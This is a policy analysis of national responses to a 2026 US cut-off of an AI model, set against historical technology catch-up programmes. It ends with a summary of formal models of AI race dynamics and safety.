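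| | Planned before 12 June | Said afterwards | Money, chips or law by December 2026 | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 103.7 billion rupees for AI, 38,000 chips, 12 model teams | Become self-reliant; get access to Mythos | Same AI budget, 20 model proposals, Chariot-1, code testing with other models, a chip programme already promised | Smaller models, more suppliers, domestic data centres |
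| EU | The 3 June package | Build European models and pool compute | The package's two laws, proposed before the order; membership of the US-led Pax Silica pact | Mostly words; domestic data centres already planned |
| UK | Twentyfold compute target, up to £500 million for sovereign AI | AI capability is central to national security | Statement of intent with Norway on compute; the Paris Call on AI safety | Words and new partnerships |
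| Canada | C$2 billion for compute | Joined other leaders' September call for control of frontier AI | The Paris Call; the existing compute programme | Words, with voluntary safety commitments |

None of the four responded with a new, funded programme for a frontier model. Gupta reports that India was "accelerating" work on one, but the models it has launched are much more modest. Regulation was a minor part of the response. In October, India promised a draft paper on AI rules within 30 days, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), but the paper is a general plan for safety and skills with no obvious link to the June order.

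The lack of visible new money in Britain and Canada is weak evidence that their governments are not building, because a decision made in the summer might not reach a budget until 2027. Some spending on defence and cyber tools also never becomes public.

The EU's entry into Pax Silica is the fact that least fits the view that a cut-off makes countries pull away. The EU joined in late June, around two weeks after the order. India had joined in February, and an Indian lawyer whom Gupta quotes wanted to use the pact to demand treatment as an ally instead of case-by-case permission. The EU's entry and the lawyer's proposal both look more like attempts to become a customer whom Washington would not cut off than attempts to pull away.

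### Other reasons to build

Several other pressures pushed these governments in the same direction, and some of them are older than Fable.

One is the general worsening of relations with Washington. Nolan mentions unexpected tariffs and President Trump's demand that Denmark surrender Greenland. Before June, the European Parliament had already replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and France, Germany and the Netherlands had moved some public systems off Microsoft. Carney's speech at Davos came five months before the order. Greenland can explain much of Europe's distrust but very little of India's. India did face American tariffs of 50% in 2025, yet it joined Pax Silica a few months later.

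Industrial policy explains more than losing access does. All four governments already wanted data centres, local AI companies and the jobs that go with them. A minister who announces an existing plan after a crisis can present it as a response, and journalists often report it that way. Budgets are better evidence than speeches, and the Indian mission's budget did not change.

Domestic firms also stood to gain. When the order came, Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, and many European politicians named it as the answer. India's government planned to take a 1–2% stake in the start-up Sarvam through its compute support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The government would therefore profit from demand for Indian models. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that talk of falling behind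 in a race suits the companies developing the technology. She recommended smaller, more efficient models for Europe.

The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from that of the order, since the order gave lobbyists their best argument in years. If Mistral wins a contract in 2027 because ministers remember June 2026, the cut-off and the company's lobbying will both have helped to cause it. To attribute a programme to the cut-off, one would want to see a change in its size, speed or direction that was not in earlier plans. India's code testing shows such a change, but its chip programme does not. The European package's dates are enough to rule it out.

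### What 18 days can show

Losing access to Fable 5 in June gave officials abroad little reason to start a project that would take years. The model was three days old when Anthropic suspended access, so no hospital or tax office had reorganised its work around it. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes. The White House adviser David Sacks also said he hoped the controls would end soon (InfoQ, 2026).

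The order proves that Washington can stop a commercial AI service worldwide without notice, and that allies get no exemption. Before June, people could only argue that this might happen. The order also shows how a government can respond within weeks. Officials can ask for access, try other models and repeat existing plans with more conviction.

The order is weak evidence of how long a future cut-off would last. It was in force for 18 of the roughly 1,300 days between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the end of June 2026, or 1.4%. By that measure, a British or Indian customer could expect to have access nearly all the time, far above the thresholds of 20% to 60% below which building was worthwhile in the earlier illustration. However, one cut-off in about 3.6 years, if the rate stayed constant, would make at least one more in the next decade about 95% likely. Both calculations rest on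 a single event. A government therefore has good reason to expect another interruption, but almost no evidence about whether it would last a weekend or five years. Insurance against a short interruption is cheap, so the case for building a frontier model depends on the risk of a long one.

Six months without a new frontier programme also cannot refute the claim that losing access makes countries build, because an 18-day cut-off would probably not produce a programme that quickly even if the claim were true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a new programme starting within six months is 20% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. Someone who began with a 50% belief in the claim should then lower it only to about 46% after seeing none (0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95)).

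Dependence may also grow, so the same 18-day order could do far more damage in 2028 than it did in 2026.

### Chip controls on China

China offers a longer test. In October 2022 the American government began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that complied, and a year later Washington restricted those as well. Washington blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed sales again in July, and in December agreed to let the company sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. China has therefore been excluded for years, but only partly, and smuggling has weakened the restrictions further.

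These controls deny China the inputs for AI rather than the finished service. China also had large AI companies before 2022, and ChatGPT is not available in its home market. China's case can show whether exclusion makes a capable country try harder, but not whether it would turn a country without an AI industry into a competitor.

There is good evidence that the controls slowed China down. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had an interest in seeing the ban lifted, but he was also admitting a weakness. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, had run into persistent technical problems and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. Earlier that summer, Kessler had told Congress that Huawei could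 make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some industry estimates were several times higher, and Kessler, as an official in charge of the controls, had reason to choose a low one.

China's small share of the world's AI compute supports the same conclusion, and without smuggled chips that share would have been perhaps a third smaller. But part of the gap with the United States exists because Chinese companies attract far less private investment. Even with free trade, they would probably have bought fewer chips than Amazon or Microsoft.

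The evidence that the controls spurred China is strongest for chips. Before 2022, Chinese companies had little reason to choose a local supplier's weaker chips over Nvidia's. The controls gave local suppliers customers who could not go elsewhere. Revenue at the Chinese chip designer Cambricon grew more than fortyfold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang wanted the controls relaxed, and Beijing was partly responsible for the fall, but no one disputes that Nvidia lost market share.

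DeepSeek also shows how scarcity can change the way engineers work. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version for China with slower links between chips to satisfy American export controls. Training splits a model across many chips that must constantly exchange results, so slow links leave chips idle. DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip's processor to manage this traffic, and designed the model so that only a fraction of it works on any given word. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour would cost $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the chips themselves. Cheaper training was worth pursuing even without the controls, and American developers pursued it too, so the controls probably affected which techniques DeepSeek found more than whether it looked for any. DeepSeek's parent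 company had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the controls began.

Beijing's own spending is harder to interpret. The state's main chip investment fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the same growth again would have produced a third round of about 300 billion. The actual figure is only some 15% above that. But the earlier growth may itself include a reaction to exclusion, because by 2019 Washington had briefly banned sales to the Chinese phone maker ZTE and restricted sales to Huawei. Three rounds are too few to separate that reaction from growth that would have happened anyway.

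China's ambitions predate these measures. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set targets for making chips at home, and a 2017 national AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030. Without the controls, Beijing would very likely still have paid for chip factories, but Chinese companies would have been much less willing to buy the factories' chips. The controls probably had their largest effect on this demand.

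Restoring access did not undo the effect of losing it. When Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips. By then China had domestic suppliers to protect, and its officials had learned that Washington could withdraw a licence as quickly as it granted one. The same could happen on a smaller scale in India if the companies that moved to Qwen in June keep using it.

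A country that loses access to an American model can still buy chips and run something else on them, as India is doing. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the chips offered through the IndiaAI Mission come from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, all of which are American companies. A country that loses access to the chips has to build an entire industry first, which China could attempt and few others can. Washington could cut off chips with a method it has already used. In August 2022, weeks before the October rules, it began restricting Nvidia's best AI chips in China by sending the company a private letter saying it now needed a licence.

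## What earlier catch-up programmes show

In August 1946, 80 years before the Fable order, the United States cut off its closest ally, Britain, from a dangerous technology. Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information with any other country, even though British and Canadian scientists had helped develop the first atomic bombs. Britain then built its own bomb through a catch-up programme, a state-backed effort to acquire a technology that other countries already have. Several such programmes have ended, so their costs and consequences are known, unlike those of India's or Europe's AI plans.

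The same questions apply to each programme: what the government feared, what it built and how much it cost, how the leading country reacted, and what happened to cooperation.

### Britain's bomb

In July 1946 a British defence committee estimated that 30 to 120 accurately delivered Soviet atomic bombs would make Britain collapse without an invasion, according to The National Archives' *'Only a bold course can save civilisation'*. Britain and the United States together would need several hundred to do the same to the Soviet Union. Ministers feared a Soviet attack, but it was the United States that had cut off Britain's access to the technology. A British bomb could plausibly remove much of the harm by deterring an attack, but domestic AI capability can rarely do the same for harms from AI.

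Britain's atomic bomb programme began before the US McMahon Act of 1946. The nuclear historian Andrew Brown dates British contingency plans for making plutonium to September 1945, and according to a British Academy chronology, ministers authorised a plutonium reactor at Windscale that December. Meanwhile, the prime minister, Clement Attlee, was pressing President Truman for cooperation. The Act ruled out a partnership that might have made a separate British bomb unnecessary, or at least cheaper.

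The main objection to Britain's bomb programme was its cost. In October 1946 the chancellor, Hugh Dalton, and the trade minister, Stafford Cripps, argued that a recovering economy could not afford £30–40 million over five years for a uranium enrichment plant. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, prevailed, reportedly saying, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." The quotation comes from an official's recollection on television in 1982, according to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), and the formal minutes of the decisive meeting on 8 January 1947 record Bevin's views more soberly. The committee met only that once, without the ministers in charge of spending, and authorised work on the bomb in special secrecy. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that the government had spent nearly £100 million with hardly any discussion in Parliament.

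Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen device hundreds of times more powerful, and Britain had to start catching up again. It tested its own hydrogen bombs in 1957. In July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement that restored nuclear sharing, after Congress had changed the law to allow it for allies that had made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons. Only Britain met that condition. Britain regained access by building its own weapons, though the Soviet launch of Sputnik nine months earlier had also convinced the US government that it needed its allies' scientists.

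There is little sign that the British programme contributed to a race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years ahead of Britain, and was competing with the United States. American officials did complain that a nuclear plant in Britain would be "insecure" and would not fit the plans for international control then before the UN, but the UN talks were already failing when the ministers met. Espionage did more damage to cooperation. In 1949 the British and American governments discussed merging their programmes, with most of the production in America. The talks collapsed after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on both programmes, confessed early in 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union.

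Another British Academy text reviews the arguments officials made for the bomb over the following decades. These included influence with the United States and a seat at disarmament talks, but officials hardly ever argued that a great nation should not rely on others. Britain mostly wanted to be a partner again. The governments that asked for Mythos in 2026 wanted something similar, but Britain, unlike them, could build what it was asking for.

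### The computers France could not buy

France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and got much less sympathy. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) made it American policy to oppose new nuclear forces outside NATO's plans. The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, wanted the most powerful American computers, which were useful for designing hydrogen bombs. Rusk weighed two such sales in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*. Blocking them would mean interfering in ordinary trade with an ally, but allowing them might make the United States look like a main supplier of the French weapons programme. Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013) records that Washington refused an export licence in May 1965.

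President de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a national computer programme, in 1966. Popular accounts trace it to this refusal, but the takeover of France's leading computer maker explains it better. In 1964 the American company General Electric took over that firm, Bull, and left the country without a large manufacturer of its own. The timing of the refusal fits, but Washington had refused some of the fastest scientific computers in the world, while the programme's new company, CII, aimed at mid-range machines for offices. Its plan for a large computer stayed vague. The Iris 80, one of its more powerful models, was about level with a machine that IBM had announced in 1964.

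The embargo also softened before Plan Calcul had produced anything. Under a compromise of October 1966, the civilian side of the CEA could buy American machines, and it received a CDC 6600 a year later and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. Sales to the weapons division remained banned, but France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country in Europe.

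Plan Calcul continued, because it was never meant to replace those few machines. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, argues that the government wanted an industrial company and ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. The programme cost several hundred million francs in its first five years. An alliance with Germany's Siemens and the Dutch company Philips broke up in 1975, when the French government decided to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, which had an American parent. All this had little effect on IBM, so the programme did not intensify competition at the top of the market.

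American policy towards France ended up close to its policy towards Britain. In the 1970s the French ordered the more powerful CDC 7600 through the manufacturer's French affiliate. IBM objected because officials had repeatedly told it that Washington forbade such sales for weapons design, according to a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Kissinger recommended an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. By then Washington was already secretly helping the French missile programme. The French said this help saved them "time and money", according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. The secrecy was partly meant to stop other allies from asking for the same help.

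Britain and France both received help after showing that they could manage without it. A government that knows this has a reason to build even if it never expects to overtake the leader.

### Europe builds a second GPS

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time from an atomic clock. A receiver on the ground works out its position from tiny differences in the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The receiver sends nothing back. The American military runs GPS, the best-known system, and lets anyone use the civilian signal for free.

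Europe built its own system, Galileo, without ever having lost access to GPS. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately blurred the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres, a practice called selective availability. *GPS versus Galileo*, an American military study from the mid-2000s, finds that Washington never blurred the signal further or withdrew it during a war or crisis, including those in Bosnia and Kosovo. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, puts the likelihood of a shutdown for Europe at nil. These are American judgements, and later that year President Bush signed a policy that reportedly led to plans for shutting off civilian GPS in some emergencies. Still, Europe's chance of keeping access was close to 100%, and in the earlier illustration no government with odds that good would build its own system just to guard against a cut-off.

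Europe had other motives for building Galileo. It had first hoped for an international civilian system under the UN, but Washington would not give up control of GPS or help run another system. European companies sold only 15% of satellite navigation receivers in Europe and 5% worldwide, and their governments wanted a bigger share. GPS also came with no guarantee of service, and in 2000 a fault left parts of Oklahoma, Kansas and Nebraska without a signal for 18 minutes. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without Galileo, Europeans would become "vassals" of the United States, a word Macron used about technology more than twenty years later.

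Washington at first tried to stop Galileo. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers that it could harm future NATO operations (AFP, *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts*, 2001). The concern was real because Galileo's planned signal overlapped with a new American military one, so American forces could not have jammed Galileo in a war without also jamming their own signal. By 2003, Lewis writes, the Americans had accepted that they could not prevent Galileo. Under a 2004 settlement, Europe kept its signals away from the American military one, and Washington agreed to adopt the European signal design for future GPS satellites.

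The prospect of a rival also improved GPS. President Clinton had promised to end selective availability by 2006, but the White House ended it in 2000, partly because officials feared it was encouraging other countries to build their own systems. Competition between a leader and a laggard produced a better free service for the whole world, and later a technical agreement. The change didn't stop Galileo, whose supporters wanted European control and a European industry at least as much as accuracy.

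French government auditors put the cost of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, at $11 billion up to 2020, ITS International reports. Including a related system that corrects GPS signals, they put the total at more than $14 billion, against an original budget of $5 billion for both. A plan for private companies to share the cost collapsed in 2007, and Galileo began its first services in December 2016, eight years after its target date. It works well now, but the European Court of Auditors' *Use of EU space services needs an extra boost* (2021) concludes that the EU has not done enough to get people and companies to use them.

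Galileo also shows how a joint project can produce another competitor. China joined as a partner in 2003, promising €200 million, but got little say over the system and no assured access to its secure signal. China then began building its own global system, on frequencies that overlapped with Galileo's secure signal. European officials now had the same complaint against China that Washington had made against them, and the talks took years.

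### Two stories about a GPS cut-off

According to a popular story, China decided to build its navigation system, BeiDou, after the United States cut off GPS in 1996 and the Chinese army lost track of two of the three missiles it had fired into the sea near Taiwan as a warning. The Diplomat (2020) repeats this story and dates the decision to 1996.

The source is Chan's 2009 article in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. The article relies on one unnamed retired officer, who spoke 13 years after the event. It also attributes the crisis to a "state-to-state" formula that Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, did not announce until 1999. A later article in the same newspaper mentions only "suggestions" of American interference.

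BeiDou began before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have started the project. Beijing Review's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System* (2016), a Chinese government white paper, dates the project's start to 1994, and a Chinese presentation published by the National Academies traces the first studies to the 1980s. The crisis may still have influenced later versions. The first version used two satellites and required the user to transmit a signal, which made it poorly suited to guiding missiles. China began studying a system that works like GPS in 1999, started building it in 2004, and completed it with the launch of the last satellite in June 2020. A humiliated army could well have argued for this more ambitious system, but no public document shows that it did.

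India has a similar story about the 1999 Kargil war, which it fought against Pakistani forces in Kashmir. According to ThePrint, the United States refused India's request for GPS data on enemy positions, and this led India to build its own system, NavIC. GPS satellites have no such data, because receivers send nothing back, so any refusal probably concerned satellite images or the more precise military signal. Lele (2016), answering a reader's question for an Indian defence institute, finds no official public information about a denial. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* traces the story to newspaper articles from 2014 and 2016. India's cabinet approved NavIC in 2006, seven years after the war, and the first satellite was launched in 2013.

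In 2026 only four of NavIC's 11 satellites could be used for positioning. A second article in ThePrint reports that another atomic clock had just failed. India built the system for independence but imported its most delicate part, the first generation of clocks, from a Swiss company. The Space Review adds that India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 exposed the system's limits, and that China gives Pakistan BeiDou's military signals. Pakistan got better service by siding with China than India did by building its own system.

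Poorly documented stories can still influence budgets if ministers believe them. But a story that first appears years after a decision is not evidence of what caused that decision. The June 2026 order is much better documented.

### India's supercomputer and Japan's Fifth Generation

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy a powerful Cray supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The United States refused, fearing that India would use it for nuclear weapons or missiles, but sold India a weaker Cray for weather forecasting. In 1986 an Indian aerospace laboratory already had a small parallel computer running, which split problems among many ordinary processors and so didn't need the special ones that Cray made. An Indian government centre unveiled the PARAM supercomputer in 1991. The popular account usually goes straight from the American refusal to PARAM, leaving out the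 weaker Cray and the earlier parallel computer.

The refusal does seem to have brought money and a deadline. The government set up the centre in 1988 and gave it three years and about 300 to 375 million rupees, between $20 million and $30 million at the time. PARAM was finished on schedule. At full size it had 256 processors from the British company Inmos and a theoretical speed of a billion calculations a second. Cray's new C90, launched the same year, could do about 16 billion, and real programs ran much closer to the theoretical speed on a Cray. India sold a few PARAM machines abroad. The United States was raising its export thresholds for everyone in the 1990s because ordinary chips were getting faster, though Indian accounts often credit PARAM with softening American policy. The project gave India skills more than a place at the frontier, and it started no rivalry with the United States.

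Japan's trade ministry launched the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982 to lead the world in computing instead of following IBM. The project was not a response to being denied technology, since Japanese companies could buy American computers and were already selling their own. It aimed to build machines that would reason by logic, converse in ordinary language and run on a new parallel design. The government spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. The researchers built working parallel machines, but by 1992 ordinary workstations could do most of the same work more cheaply. The ministry gave the software away, and the project had almost no commercial effect.

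Although Japan's Fifth Generation project never came close to its goals, it produced the clearest competitive reaction of all these programmes. *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, warned Americans that they might lose their lead in computing to Japan. That year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over a decade, more than twice the Japanese project's budget. Britain started its £350 million Alvey programme the same year. A dozen or so American companies formed a research consortium, and in 1984 Congress relaxed the antitrust rules for such ventures. DARPA's managers had wanted a large computing programme anyway, but the Japanese project helped them to sell it to Congress.

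Japan's case supports the third step of the four-step claim, that new programmes intensify competition at the frontier, but not the first two, because Japan was not excluded. The reaction depended on how threatening the programme looked. Britain's secret bomb project and India's cheap supercomputer provoked no such reaction.

### The countries that did not build

These countries are all well known because they built something, so looking only at them makes it seem that exclusion leads to building. Testing that claim means taking every country that was left out and could have built, and counting how many did.

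Canada is the best comparison with Britain. Its scientists also worked on the wartime bomb, it had its own uranium, and in September 1945 it started the first nuclear reactor outside the United States. The McMahon Act cut both countries off from American nuclear information on the same day. Canada never built a bomb, and instead relied on American protection and sold reactors.

Many other countries, like Canada, could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. In 2004 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, cited estimates that at least 40 countries had the know-how. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some but dismantled them. By that count, about 30 countries could have built the bomb and did not. Alliances and the non-proliferation treaty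 explain much of this, so the share of countries that would build the bomb without them must be higher.

For satellite navigation, a rough test of ability is an economy at least as large as India's in 2006, the year it approved NavIC. Nine economies outside the United States passed, counting the EU as one:

| Response to depending on GPS | Economies |
|---|---|
| Built an independent system | EU, China, India, Russia (inherited from the Soviet Union) |
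| Built a regional supplement to GPS | Japan |
| Relied on foreign systems | Brazil, Canada, Mexico, South Korea |

Five of the nine therefore did not build an independent system, though Mexico had hardly any space industry and South Korea has since begun work on its own system for the 2030s. Japan chose the least expensive serious option on the list. According to Lewis, it committed in a 1998 statement with Washington to satellites that worked with GPS and had no military role. Japan avoided the quarrel that Europe had.

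Britain has since faced a similar choice. According to *Lost signals*, it lost part of its access to Galileo when it left the EU, considered its own satellites and soon gave up because of the cost. It is building a cheaper backup with atomic clocks, fibre-optic cables and ground transmitters. Britain paid for a bomb it could not afford in 1947 but not for navigation satellites, presumably because losing part of Galileo while GPS kept working was a much smaller danger than a Soviet attack.

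The opposite selection problem also arises, because governments sometimes build without being excluded. In the years of Plan Calcul, Britain used public money to merge its computer companies into ICL, and West Germany subsidised its own industry. Neither faced an American embargo like the one on France, but fear of IBM was enough to make them act. A history that covers only France will therefore overstate the embargo's role.

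These counts are crude, and "able to build" is a matter of judgement. They suggest that even among capable countries, only a minority, somewhere between a fifth and a half, responded to dependence with a full independent programme. Among all excluded countries, the share is tiny.

### Why some caught up

The programmes took from three to more than twenty years. How much that mattered depended on how far the leader moved in the meantime.

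| Programme | From approval to a working system | The leader by then |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's bomb | 1947 to 1952 | Hydrogen device four weeks later |
| Plan Calcul | 1966 to about 1970 | Much faster machines from CDC and IBM |
| Galileo | 1999 to 2016 | A better GPS that did the same job |
| BeiDou | 1994 to 2000 (regional), 2020 (global) | A better GPS that did the same job |
| NavIC | 2006 to 2016 | A better GPS that did the same job |
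| PARAM | 1988 to 1991 | A Cray about 16 times as fast on paper |
| Fifth Generation | 1982 to 1992 | Cheap workstations that did most of the same work |

Galileo and BeiDou were useful even though they came after GPS. A position accurate to a few metres was as useful in 2016 as in 1999, and the new satellites added to GPS coverage instead of competing with it. *GPS versus Galileo* cites an estimate that GPS alone may cover only 55% of a typical city, because buildings block the signals, against 95% for the two systems together. Britain's atomic bomb was out of date within a month, but an atomic bomb still deters when other countries have more powerful weapons. By contrast, an office manager in 1970 had no similar reason to choose an Iris 80 over a newer IBM computer.

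Persistence mattered almost as much. The EU kept paying for Galileo after its cost had more than doubled, and China kept paying for BeiDou for a quarter of a century. India had seven navigation satellites in orbit by 2016 but then let the system deteriorate. The successful programmes also had a customer that could not switch to another supplier, usually the armed forces, whereas CII had to win over companies that could buy from IBM.

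Knowledge was the other advantage. British scientists returned from the American bomb project knowing how to build a bomb. Japan's trade ministry ran a successful catch-up programme in chip manufacturing from 1976 to 1980, just before the Fifth Generation. The Japanese companies knew what to aim for because IBM and others were already making advanced chips, and by the early 1980s the Japanese companies led the world in memory chips. The Fifth Generation was instead based on a prediction of where computing would go next, and the prediction was wrong.

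### What carries over to AI

Knowledge is easier to get in AI than in any of these fields, because researchers publish many of their methods, engineers change employers, and open-weight models are free to download. A country that is behind does not need the equivalent of the British scientists who brought home what they had learned on the Manhattan Project.

Time and money are both obstacles to catching up in AI. A programme approved in June 2026 should deliver before the spring of 2032, which is when it would finish if it took as long as the British bomb. A training run takes months, and DeepSeek came close to the frontier within a few years of its founding. But a country that catches up has to do it again the next year, whereas a navigation satellite lasts for a decade or more.

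Galileo's $11 billion averages a little over $400 million a year across the 26 years the auditors covered, which Meta spent in about two days of 2025. Britain's bomb cost perhaps 0.15% of national output a year. The same share of Britain's economy today would be around $6 billion a year, or a month of Meta's spending. A middle power trying to match the leaders in AI would have to spend a share of its income many times larger than Britain did in 1947, to guard against something ministers fear much less than a Soviet attack.

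Public services can manage with an AI model somewhat behind the frontier, much as a car can navigate by Galileo even though Europe built it after GPS. Small gaps matter in cyber defence, so Britain's nuclear programme is a warning there. After Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, ministers decided they had to build a hydrogen bomb too.

Restoring access is also unlikely to end a programme once it has begun. Plan Calcul continued after the compromise on computers, Galileo continued after selective availability ended, and China kept supporting its own chips after the ban on Nvidia's H20 was lifted. By the time access returns, a programme has engineers, contractors and a minister with an interest in continuing it. If a longer cut-off than the one in June persuades Germany or Japan to fund a frontier model, Washington will probably not be able to end that programme by restoring access.

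## Do more competitors, or closer ones, make AI development less safe?

Whether a frontier programme in a country such as Germany or Japan made AI more dangerous would depend on how careful the programme was and how the companies at the frontier reacted to it.

The basic worry about racing is that a developer rushing to build its next AI system has less time to study the current one, and studying a system is part of how researchers learn to make it safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that racing therefore reduces expected safety progress at every level of AI ability.

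That argument doesn't settle whether a weak competitor far behind would make the leaders go faster. Several formal models address this question, but nobody has tested them on real AI developers, and most of their numbers are invented. They are therefore mainly useful for showing when an extra competitor is dangerous.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The payoffs are:

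- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − e if another team wins safely
- 0 for every team after a disaster

Enmity, e, measures how much worse a team considers a rival's safe win than its own, on a scale from 0 to 1. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. We can then work out the leader's level of safety in four steps.

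1. The leader chooses safety s.
2. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it.
3. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s.
4. The runner-up accepts defeat if (1 − e) × s is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ ÷ e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so its safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead would raise safety to 0.4 and lower the chance of disaster to 60%.

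An entrant further behind than the current runner-up has no effect, because it would have to give up even more safety to win. It therefore has less reason to try, and the leader can ignore it. An entrant between the leader and the runner-up shortens the lead and makes the leader less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, which fits neither France nor China very well. If enmity differs, the same steps apply to each rival separately, dividing its distance behind the leader by its enmity. The leader's safety is the smallest of these results, or 1 if they are all above 1. The table starts with a hostile runner-up (e = 1) that is 0.2 behind the leader.

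| Entrant | Leader's safety |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Hostile (e = 1), 0.5 behind | 0.20 |
| Hostile (e = 1), 0.05 behind | 0.05 |
| Half as hostile (e = 0.5), 0.05 behind | 0.10 |
| Friendly (e = 0.2), 0.05 behind | 0.20 |

A friendly country can nearly catch up with the leader without making the leader less careful, because the friendly country would rather see the leader win safely than win dangerously itself.

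Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that, when capabilities are known, extra teams always increase the danger. This result is an average over random capabilities, so a particular entrant can still be harmless. The average gap between the best two teams is μ ÷ (n + 1), where μ is the range of capabilities and n is the number of teams, so it falls from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. The result assumes that a newcomer is as likely as any other team to be near the front, which poorly describes most national AI programmes, whose chips and budgets are a small fraction of the leaders'.

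### When capabilities are hidden

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c ÷ (e × n − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the number of teams directly affects every team's choice. With e = 0.5, a team with capability 0.6 chooses safety of 0.4 against one rival and 0.3 against two. It takes the extra risk even if the second rival has no chance of winning, because it doesn't know that rival's capability.

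Adding teams has an opposite effect too. Only teams with low capability take big risks here, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be one of them. Which effect is larger depends on μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
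| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 10% | 22% |
| Only its own | 5 | 3% | 1% |

More teams lower the risk only in the last row, where capabilities are hidden and skill dominates. AI is somewhere between hidden and public, because developers release models that anyone can test but keep stronger ones internal. Nobody has a good estimate of μ.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the competitor with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)), where e here is the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when m = 1, 73% when m = 5 and 88% when m = 10. As m grows without limit,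 this model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners on safety gives a state little advantage when luck decides the race. Decisiveness also determines whether making capabilities public reduces risk. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and harder when they learn that they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that.

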